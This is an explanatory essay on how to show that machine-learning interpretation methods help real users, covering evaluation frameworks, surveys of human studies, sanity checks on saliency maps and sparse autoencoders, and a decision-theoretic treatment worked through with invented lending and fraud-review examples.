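# Showing that an interpretation method helps with a real problem: domain tests and human studies of trust

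## What it means for an interpretation to be relevant

An interpretation method extracts what a machine-learning model has learned, or why it gave a particular output, in a form people can read. The result may be a heatmap laid over an image, a ranked list of features, a few rules or a sentence. Researchers have proposed many such methods, but have found it harder to show that the results help anyone, for example that a biologist picks a better experiment or a rejected loan applicant learns what to change.

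### What goes in and what comes out

A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores applicants on three features. It adds 2 points for every $1,000 of monthly income, subtracts 0.1 for every percentage point of available credit in use, and adds 0.3 for every year since the applicant opened their first credit account. The average applicant earns $5,000 a month, uses 30% of their available credit, opened their first account 12 years ago, and scores one point above the pass mark. A new applicant earns $4,000 a month, uses 80% of their available credit, and opened their first account two years ago. This applicant scores nine points below the pass mark, so the lender refuses the loan.

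A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on one prediction. For a model that only adds up weighted features, a natural choice is the weight times the distance from the average, φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ). That gives −2 for income, −5 for credit use and −3 for history, which add up to the ten-point difference between this applicant and the average one. More generally, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and one input with *d* features and returns *d* scores. LIME and SHAP are two such methods common in lending. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the real one near the input and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and estimates what each contributes to the prediction.

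The invented lender hardly needs either, since anyone can read its model's three weights. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, use the term model-based interpretability for building a model simple enough to read. One of their examples is a list of seven if–then rules, derived by other researchers from the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation will have a stroke within a year. Post hoc interpretability extracts information from a finished model, usually one too complicated to read, without altering it. Examples include heatmaps for image classifiers and most uses of LIME and SHAP. Simple models can be less accurate on complicated data, which is why people accept black boxes and explain them afterwards. Murdoch and colleagues prefer a readable model where it predicts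 well enough and suits its audience.

### The three standards

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by its predictive accuracy, its descriptive accuracy and its relevancy.

Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. If a lender's model is wrong about who repays, even a perfect explanation of the model won't help anyone understand repayment. The data used to measure accuracy must resemble the population of interest (patients from one hospital may not represent those at another). A model with good average accuracy can still have a high error rate for one group.

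Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. For the three-weight model, the attribution is exact. For a neural network, nobody knows exactly what the model has learned, so descriptive accuracy is hard to measure, and researchers often show a few hand-picked examples that look reasonable instead. Simulation is a better check, though still a partial one. The researcher builds known relationships into artificial data, trains a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and tests whether the interpretation recovers those relationships.

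Murdoch and colleagues call an interpretation relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". A domain problem is a question or decision that exists outside interpretability research. In their genomics example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. These interpretations should be consistent with one another, but none can replace the others.

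*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes three people who need different explanations of the same loan model. A loan officer checking a recommendation may want to see similar applicants whom the bank approved. A rejected applicant wants to know which few factors to change before applying again, and an executive wants to know whether the model generally relies on defensible grounds. Whether a method is relevant therefore depends on who will use it and for what. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) similarly calls interpretability poorly specified until someone names an audience and a problem.

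The definition is easily loosened in practice. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, a medical-statistics paper, adopts all three standards but describes relevancy as presenting insights in a way that decision-makers can reasonably understand. This is a weaker requirement, because a doctor can understand a chart and still learn nothing relevant to the patient.

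### Accurate and useless, useful-looking and wrong

An interpretation can be completely accurate without being relevant. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer went to court for an explanation. The firm could in principle have handed over the scoring algorithm, which is as faithful as a description of the model could be. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) stated that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

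A short, readable list can fail the same audience. In the invented example credit use has the largest score, and rightly so. Yet if the applicant paid off every card, the total would rise by eight points and still fall one short. Income has the smallest score, and a raise to $8,500 a month would win approval by itself. (So would thirty more years of credit history.)

Cheon and colleagues found this pattern in models they trained on public lending data. United States law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and many lenders choose these reasons by attribution score. The researchers listed the four top-scoring features for each refused applicant and checked whether the applicant could reverse the decision by changing any one of them. For a logistic regression on one home-loan dataset, 92.7% of the LIME lists and 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no single feature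 that the applicant could change to reverse the decision.

The methods only partly explain those figures. Only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have won approval by changing a single feature, so even a perfect list would not have helped the other 59%. Within the 41%, by simple division, LIME named a workable feature for about 18% of people and SHAP for about 55%. The same four features might still help someone with a different problem, such as a loan officer checking the grounds for a refusal.

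The opposite failure is harder to notice because the output looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that draw heatmaps over the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when all the weights were random. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. A crisp outline of a bird from either Guided method is therefore not evidence of why the network answered "bird", though anyone shown it would suppose that it was.

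*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that whether a method passes the test depends on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed on purpose-built images containing several objects. This complicates the verdict on individual methods, but the warning against judging a heatmap by eye still holds.

It has also turned up in research on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a very large set. A second language model then describes each feature in words, and researchers score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to trained language models and to copies with random weights. In many settings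 the scores were similar, particularly for the larger models, even though the features differed. Features from the random copies tended to respond to single words or word fragments, while those from the trained models grew less tied to particular words in deeper layers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Training could still adjust the other parts, so the similar scores do not prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. A second experiment, on artificial data with known features, gives stronger evidence against the autoencoders. In the more realistic of its two settings, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining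 about 71% of the variance.

### Two routes to showing relevance

Murdoch and colleagues warned that researchers often focus on a new kind of output and ignore what real problem it could solve. They described two ways to address this.

Murdoch and colleagues describe two ways to show that an interpretation method is relevant. The stronger, in their view, is to use it to solve a domain problem. Their example is iterative random forests, a method that identified gene interactions biologists could investigate in further experiments. They call the relevancy of an interpretation used directly like this "indisputable". The second way is a study in which people perform a task with the help of the interpretation, such as rating how far they trust a model's predictions. Murdoch and colleagues consider these studies vital but less direct. The studies are difficult to design well, and the participants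 usually come from services like Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where members of the public do small paid jobs online.

The ranking follows from the definition of relevancy, which requires an audience and a problem. Solving a domain problem involves both. A study of crowd workers usually uses a substitute for each, so someone has to argue that the result carries over. In a small experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, 11 people looked at interpretations of two networks, one of which had part of its weights scrambled, and tried to identify the more accurate one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only the new method, which groups pixels into a hierarchy of scored regions, helped people do better than chance. The task has the merit of having right answers, but few people outside a laboratory have to choose between a working network and a deliberately damaged copy of it.

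"Indisputable" still seems too strong. Solving a problem shows that the interpretation mattered only if the solution depended on it, and a simpler analysis of the same data might have found the same genes. The objection to human studies is also largely about who takes part, and researchers can recruit doctors or loan officers, though this takes money and effort.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In the first level, application-grounded evaluation, real users do real tasks. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's explanations, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or discover more. The task can be shortened if the participants are still experts. An important baseline is how much a human-written explanation would have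 helped.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. These studies are cheaper and allow larger samples. They suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand under time pressure.

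Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features a model uses, and shows that a method does better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the property, though it can also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

The two schemes overlap without matching exactly.

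| Kind of evidence | Murdoch and colleagues | Doshi-Velez and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists use the interpretation to answer their own question | Domain problem solved | Closest to application-grounded, though there may be no experiment on users |
| Practitioners do their own work with and without the interpretation | Both routes at once | Application-grounded |
| Lay people do a simplified task | Human study | Human-grounded |
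| A formal measure, with no people | Neither route; may bear on descriptive accuracy | Functionally-grounded |

The schemes differ most in the second row. A trial in which doctors diagnose patients is a human study, and Murdoch and colleagues rank human studies below solved problems. It is also a direct test on the domain problem, which Doshi-Velez and Kim rank highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim's division is more useful here because it separates studies by task and participant, and the weakness of crowd-worker studies lies in their tasks and participants.

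The bottom row covers the randomisation tests on heatmaps and the scores for sparse autoencoders. A method that fails such a test is unfit for any problem that depends on what the model learned, but passing does not show that a given audience can use the method's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the evaluation match the claim. A researcher who has measured only how few features a model uses can claim that the model is sparser, but would need to test it with doctors to claim that it improves diagnosis.

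## Why new methods appear without a problem they solve

Many papers on interpretation methods use neither domain tests nor human studies to show that their method helps with a real problem. They present a new form of output, such as a heatmap or a tree of image regions, with only a few examples that look sensible. Murdoch and colleagues say researchers fall into this pitfall partly because a model has so many possible interpretations that they can always find one nobody has published.

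For example, a researcher could explain a loan refusal to the applicant with three scores, a short rule, the most similar approved customer, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, or a sentence written by a language model. Each of these explanations has many variants, and a researcher can invent another without meeting an applicant.

### Examples that cannot fail

Suppose a new method produces sensible heatmaps for 50 of 1,000 test images and nonsense for the rest. An author who needs six pictures for a paper can pick them from those 50, and the figure will look the same as if the method had worked on all 1,000. If the author drew the six at random, the chance of getting six sensible ones would be about one in 86 million. Murdoch and colleagues call hand-picked evidence "unfalsifiable" for this reason.

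Authors can also hide a failure by choosing which label to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky. The heatmap for "husky" looks much the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute", because such maps tend to follow the edges in a picture whatever the label. A reader who sees only the husky map will think it explains the model's answer. Rudin complained that papers increasingly showed only the map for the correct label.

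### What the field rewards

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) puts much of the blame on incentives. Conferences accept papers on new methods without asking for an application, while reviewers may dismiss a working application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat the old ones on a shared benchmark. Interpretability has no agreed benchmark, so authors largely choose their own test. This is the judgement of people who work in the field, who offer little measurement of the incentives.

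In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) describes something similar at a 2023 workshop he helped organise. The workshop, "XAI in action", asked specifically for applications of explainable AI (XAI), another name for much of this field. Srinivas recalls that the organisers were surprised by how few they received. His favourite used XAI to improve the manufacture of solar cells.

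Orgad and colleagues also list research habits that keep results from being useful. Many studies of language models examine the prediction of a single next word or word fragment, whereas people use these models to write whole passages. Many papers leave out comparisons with ordinary alternatives, although simple prompting often beats interpretability methods at steering a model. Even a method that works can be hard to adopt, because users need specialised software and a good knowledge of the model's internals. Most methods also need direct access to the model's weights, which developers of the most powerful models often keep private. Researchers therefore get little feedback from users, which gives them less reason to design methods for practical use.

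A well-funded team can make the same mistake even with careful measurements. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activity for a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they could not say what a better score implied about what autoencoders could do. They learned far more from tasks with an outside standard of success. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

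### How many papers test their explanations on people

The best-known count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months working with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, including preprints. They excluded reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English.

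The first query searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". The second kept only papers that also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". Three people with a background in the field then scored each remaining paper on whether it tested its method with humans.

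| Step | Papers left | Share of the first set |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability terms in title or abstract | 18,254 | 100% |
| Terms for human testing as well | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic, after 16 removals | 237 | 1.30% |
| Human evaluation of the method | 128 | 0.70% |

Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

The 0.7% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Nobody scored the 18,001 papers that the second query removed, and the headline figure treats all of them as having no human study. The search terms do not include "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment. The query would also miss an abstract that reports "an experiment with 40 radiologists", or a paper that describes its participants only in the main text. The first set is also very broad. It includes papers that only apply an existing method,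 and some that use explanations for scientific discovery, which Suh and colleagues agree may not need a human study.

Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers that tested with users only to 7%. Other counts suggest that the error could be larger. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested with users, and a review of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, in which eight did. Both reviews drew on much narrower sets of papers, so neither gives the true rate for the whole field. At either rate, though, most papers would still lack a test with users.

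The finding about the 237 papers is more reliable because people read them. All of the papers used words in the title or abstract that suggest human involvement, but 109 (46%) contained no human evaluation of the method. Some of these 109 had trained their model on data from humans or compared its output with human labels. Others argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

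Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable. Others had them compare it with a competing explanation full of grammatical errors.

### Methods ahead of foundations

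Rudin was already making this complaint in 2018, when she wrote that the field had "strayed away from the needs of real problems". She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team could read a model's results, notice errors in the data, and correct them. She argued that researchers should stop attaching explanations to black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read.

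In *Position*, a more recent critique written for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, accept that nobody yet knows how to build a readable version of a large language model. They argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before settling what an explanation is for, which properties it needs, how to test for them, and what someone should do with the result. Later work then has little to build on, because two methods with different unstated goals cannot be compared.

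One survey covered 617 papers from recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. It classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method and found a formal definition of the explanatory goal in only 11%. Although 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model being explained, only 11% included a user study.

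These percentages are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, and the 12% error rate is as large as the share of papers with user studies. The survey also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where such studies are more common. It gives a less extreme picture than Suh and colleagues, from a narrower set of papers. The finding that new methods dominate is more reliable than the smaller percentages, since a 12% error rate could not turn 77% into a minority.

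Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Together they had used 40 different methods. They most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (18 people) or because it was popular (16). Ten cited rigorous research behind the method. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

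Yet 26 of the 34 called the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues take this as a sign of potential. But they warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found that practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The answers are also hard to interpret without knowing what those projects would have achieved with no explanation.

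One could object that deep learning also grew out of trial and error, with theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see whether predictions had improved. The reply is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Early deep learning had shared tests but no agreed definitions, so interpretability may need tests more urgently than theory.

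### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues propose judging work by its actionability, meaning whether its insights lead someone to a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They divide actionability into concreteness, which is how precisely the work states the action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful. "Could inform safety research" scores low on concreteness, while a specification with implementation details scores high.

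Orgad and colleagues give a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues as an example of work low on both dimensions. The paper described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns in the text to stored information, but it recommended no action. Other researchers later used the idea to edit individual facts in a model without retraining it, and tested whether the edits worked. Orgad and colleagues place that later research high on both.

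Some work falls between the two because it is concrete but untested, such as proposed procedures for verifying a scientific model so that researchers can trust its predictions. Orgad and colleagues give no example of work with high validation but low concreteness, presumably because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it.

Authors can miss this standard even when they are aiming for it. At a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Other reviewers of the same paper may have disagreed, and the papers without a flag had not necessarily led to any action. The share is probably higher elsewhere, because these authors had chosen to submit to a workshop on this theme.

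The history of the memory idea also complicates the critics' case, because a strict test of usefulness in 2021 would have counted against the paper that made the later editing methods possible.

### The defence of curiosity

David Bau, who runs a laboratory that studies the internals of AI models, made the case for curiosity at a workshop in December 2025. He was responding to Nanda and colleagues, who want researchers to choose problems by their likely effect on AI safety. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recounts that by 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were making spectacles, a valuable practical product. Galileo then ground their glass into lenses for a telescope, which impressed the Venetian Senate because it could pick out distant ships. He also pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw moons circling Jupiter.

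Bau thinks AI puts researchers in a similar position. For the first time, they have a second example of intelligence, and they can take it apart. They can now use experiments to study questions such as what it means to think or believe, and he would pursue these questions even without a practical reason.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was far from idle, since he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed, revised the text, and replied that some questions are more important than others. This concession matters, because whether the Earth goes round the Sun is a question outside the craft of making lenses. It is a domain problem in the sense that Murdoch and colleagues intend, and the telescope helped to answer it. The story therefore supports research that serves no practical purpose, but does much less for a method that answers no question at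 all. (Galileo is also a hand-picked example.)

Bau's position is closer to the critics' than the title of his talk suggests. He considers work that expands human understanding the most important category of research, and he singles out a paper that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. Orgad and colleagues cite the same paper as both concrete and validated, because human players could learn the concepts. Not everyone accepts that applications are scarce. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes the number of success stories as "rising fast", even as outsiders remain sceptical or dismissive.

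The critics do not object to basic science. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods presented as useful to users or other stakeholders, but exempt research on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative and say it need not be actionable immediately.

Researchers still disagree about when exploratory work must face an outside test. Nanda and colleagues accept projects that begin in curiosity, but want them tested on a proxy task, an objective task that stands in for the real goal, because researchers easily fool themselves. Orgad and colleagues want the whole field to track what its insights make possible. Bau sets no such test. One reader of Nanda and colleagues' post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding such predictions drives people away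 from the most important work. Past research cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows which discoveries a stricter rule would have prevented or how many dead ends it would have cut short.

It is also unclear how much work the exemption covers. In the survey of 617 papers, 31% dealt with explanations in terms of concepts, including sparse autoencoders, and 19% with the internal mechanisms of models. If all of this counts as basic science, the critics have exempted a large part of the field. A reasonable way to apply the exemption is by what each paper promises. An author who wants only to understand a network should provide evidence about the network, but one who promises safer models or better-informed doctors should test that claim.

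### How to spot the pitfall in a paper

Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist for papers on explainability. Together with the faults that the other critics describe, it suggests several warning signs:

- The stated goal is circular, for example to make a model interpretable by producing interpretable features, with no account of who needs to learn what.
- No possible result of the experiments would have counted against the main claim.
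- Pictures serve as the validation. The author does not say how they were chosen, or shows explanations only for correct labels.
- The application appears in the introduction, often as a phrase like "helps trust", and never in the experiments.
- The method competes only with other interpretation methods, never with a simpler technique or with no explanation.
- There is a human study, but the paper does not say who took part, or it asked them only whether they liked the explanation.

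A paper that shows one such sign is not necessarily bad. Srinivas admits that the people who wrote the checklist do not always meet it, and says some items will not apply to a given project or may be too hard for now. He is stricter about claims that would be hard to refute by experiment, and thinks authors should consider removing them.

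## Naming the decision, the audience and the comparison first

Anyone who wants to demonstrate that an interpretation method is useful should begin with a short written statement. It should name the people who will use the interpretation, the decision it should change, what counts as a better outcome, and what those people would use without it. (Orgad and colleagues also begin their checklist for researchers with a specific problem and an audience.)

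The claim that a method "helps doctors trust the model" doesn't specify which doctors, what they would do differently, or what the method is compared with. More trust is also an improvement only when the model is right. A testable version of the claim might be that emergency doctors who see the model's risk score and its three main reasons will miss fewer heart attacks than doctors who see the score alone, without ordering more unnecessary scans.

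Vague aims like this are common. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 wanted their explanations to enhance trust, but only four had run a user study.

Researchers should name the decision, the audience and the comparison before they see the results. A researcher who tries a method on twenty decisions and reports only the one it improved has hand-picked the evidence, much like an author who shows only the best heatmaps.

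### An invented example: which payments to block

Suppose a bank's software flags 100 payments as suspicious, and reviewers must block or allow each one. Thirty of the payments are fraudulent. Allowing a fraudulent payment costs the bank 100, and blocking an honest one costs it 20.

Without more information, reviewers have to treat every payment alike. Allowing them all costs 3,000, and blocking them all costs 1,400. The bank has a model that gives 50 of the payments a high score and 50 a low one. The high group contains 26 frauds and the low group contains four. If the reviewers block only the high group, they wrongly block 24 payments, at a cost of 480, and miss four frauds, at a cost of 400, for a total of 880.

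| Policy | Wrongly blocked | Missed frauds | Correct decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 30 | 70 | 3,000 |
| Block everything | 70 | 0 | 30 | 1,400 |
| Block the high group only | 24 | 4 | 72 | 880 |

The score can therefore save up to 520. Suppose the bank's cost is 1,000 when real reviewers use the score, because they sometimes overrule it on a hunch. They save 400 of the possible 520, and using the score better could save the other 120. Saving more than 520 would require information the score lacks, such as the age of the account or what the customer says in a phone call.

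How useful the score looks depends heavily on the outcome measured. Allowing everything gives 70 correct decisions and using the score gives 72, so the score would look almost useless in a study that measured only accuracy. But using it cuts costs by more than two-thirds.

The costs also determine whether this decision is worth studying. Blocking a payment is the better choice when the chance of fraud is above 20/(100 + 20), or about 17%. The high group is well above that threshold, at 52%, and the low group is below it, at 8%. If a missed fraud cost 300 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and the best policy would be to block both groups. The score would then make no difference to the decision, so a study could not show the value of an explanation that only helped reviewers use the score.

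### The best an ideal user could do

This calculation comes from statistical decision theory. Jessica Hullman argues in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it improves and describe how people are expected to use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), the paper behind the post, defines a decision task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before any further information arrives. The information a person sees before acting is called a signal.

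One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores ε either way, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. The doctor should order the biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε. Choosing ε is a medical judgement, so the interpretability researcher has to get the value from someone medically qualified.

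An ideal user knows how often each signal accompanies each state, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. With a signal *V*, this user's average score is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ],

where *a* is the action, *s* the state and *u* the score. Without a signal, the ideal user must choose one action for every case and scores R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The difference, R(V) − R(∅), is the value of the information. It is the most that an ideal user can gain from the signal. If costs count as negative scores, the value of the fraud score is −880 − (−1,400) = 520 per 100 payments.

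With real data the ideal score is harder to estimate. No two chest X-rays are identical, so an ideal user who had memorised the outcome for each one would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases held back from the calculation. People may also disagree about how serious each error is. Doctors, for example, may weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. The researcher can then repeat the calculation for many thresholds. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as informative for any decision about that state.

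The ideal score can also leave out something users care about. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. They would do worse on a measure of regret, although the explanation told them something important. Another reader pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably avoid even an accurate black box. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the wrong decision problem. A bank or hospital that wants defensible decisions should include defensibility in the outcome from the start.

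### Why an ideal user needs no explanation

Most explanation methods calculate their output *z* from an input *x* and the model's prediction ŷ. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal user can follow any strategy that uses the explanation without receiving it, because they can calculate the explanation *z* from the input *x* and the prediction ŷ. Similarly, telling a perfect calculator that 391 is 17 times 23 adds no information, though most people would find it helpful. If the ideal user has all the model's inputs, even the prediction is redundant, because the model calculated it from those inputs.

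The result depends on what the user can see. Suppose that ten of the 50 low-scoring payments came from new accounts, and that these ten include three of the four frauds in the low group. Blocking all ten would add a cost of 140 for the seven honest payments wrongly stopped but save 300 by catching the three frauds, so the total cost would fall from 880 to 720. Reviewers who see only the score cannot tell which accounts are new, so an explanation that mentions the account's age could save them up to 160, even if they already make perfect use of the score.

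Ideal reviewers with the full payment record would have blocked those ten payments without the explanation. The explanation could still help real reviewers, who might never look at the age of the account. It would do so by making up for a human limitation, and a researcher should be able to say which one.

In one possibility Guo and colleagues describe, a user extracts less information from the record than it contains, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to use. In another, the user understands the odds but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this user judge whether the prediction is right by comparing the reasons given for it with their own knowledge. A person who knows nothing about either fraud or the model has no basis for that comparison and needs a direct statement of how likely the prediction is to be correct. This is one reason to be cautious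 about interpreting a study in which lay participants gain nothing from an explanation designed for specialists.

### Finding the gap before testing the explanation

Guo and colleagues recommend checking whether performance on a task has room to improve before showing anyone an explanation. The researcher calculates how much an ideal user could gain from the information in each case. If that gain is small compared with the score from taking the same action in every case, the researcher should find a different task.

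If the gain is large enough, the researcher asks the intended users to make the decisions without explanations, and calculates how much useful information their decisions leave out. This calculation treats the decisions as information that an ideal user could use. If a reviewer blocked every honest payment and allowed every fraud, an ideal user could reverse each decision and make no mistakes, so the calculation would find no missing information even though every decision was wrong. Finally, the researcher runs a randomised experiment that compares people with and without the explanation, and can then compare the improvement with what was possible.

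A more accurate model does not necessarily offer more potential benefit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the combined value of the model's information and the person's own is usually what matters. A model that finds only the fraud that reviewers already catch could score well on a benchmark without saving the bank any money.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no useful information that was missing from the participants' own decisions, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.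 Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the lack of improvement in the second experiment. That is plausible, but they already knew the results and tested the method on only two experiments.

When users fall short of the ideal, the next step is to find out why. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, distinguish four causes. In the payments example, a reviewer might start with the wrong idea of how common fraud is, misread the display, or give the score too much or too little weight. A reviewer might also judge the odds correctly but choose the wrong action. For example, a reviewer who thought the two kinds of error were equally costly would allow the ten payments from new accounts, because only 30% of them are fraudulent. Telling that reviewer the real costs would probably help more than a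 better explanation of the model.

Participants in an experiment also need to know the consequences of errors and have enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. A randomised study without this information can still show that an explanation improved accuracy, but not that participants decided badly, because they had no way to work out the best decision.

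### Choosing the baseline

The problem statement should include what people use now, because the bank needs that comparison to decide whether to change anything. But the comparison may not show whether an improvement comes from the explanation. Suppose the reviewers cost the bank 1,300 without the model, 1,000 with its score, and 980 with the score and an explanation. The new system saves 320, but 300 of that comes from the score and 20 from adding the explanation.

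To isolate the other 20, the researcher needs a group that sees the same payments and scores without an explanation. If the group with explanations does better, access to the prediction cannot be the reason, but the content of the explanation may not be the reason either. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for the real heatmap. Some studies therefore include a placebo explanation.

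**The model's confidence** is a harder baseline to beat, because users often mainly need to know when to doubt the model, and a single number can provide that. An explanation that does better than this number is doing more than signalling doubt. In the product-review experiment, participants in the control condition saw the model's confidence, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point.

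A confidence figure has to be clear as well as accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which participants decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. If the screen labels a figure only as "the model's confidence", participants cannot tell whether it applies to the prediction they are looking at or to the model's predictions overall. A model that is right about 80% of all flights might still be wrong half the time when it predicts a delay. The figure should apply to the prediction on the screen, and researchers should explain this in the instructions.

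Comparing against a simpler, readable model tests whether the bank needs the complicated model at all. Suppose a rule that fits on a card also sorts the payments into two groups of 50, but puts 25 frauds in the high group instead of 26. Following it exactly would cost 500 for wrongly blocked payments and 500 for missed frauds, a total of 1,000. The reviewers' decisions already cost 1,000 with the complicated model's better score, so its explanation has to bring the cost below that. Real reviewers might not follow the card exactly either, so the researcher should test it with them too. If the complicated model and its explanation lead to a lower cost, the simpler system would not have done the job as well. But the two systems differ in both the model and the explanation, so the researcher cannot tell from this comparison which one made the difference.

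A researcher who can run only one comparison group should usually show that group the model's confidence, provided it is reliable. This keeps the model the same, and it is easy enough that a sensible developer would try it first. Nanda and colleagues give similar advice for work on the internals of language models in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing a new method only after these have failed.

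### When nobody can name the decision yet

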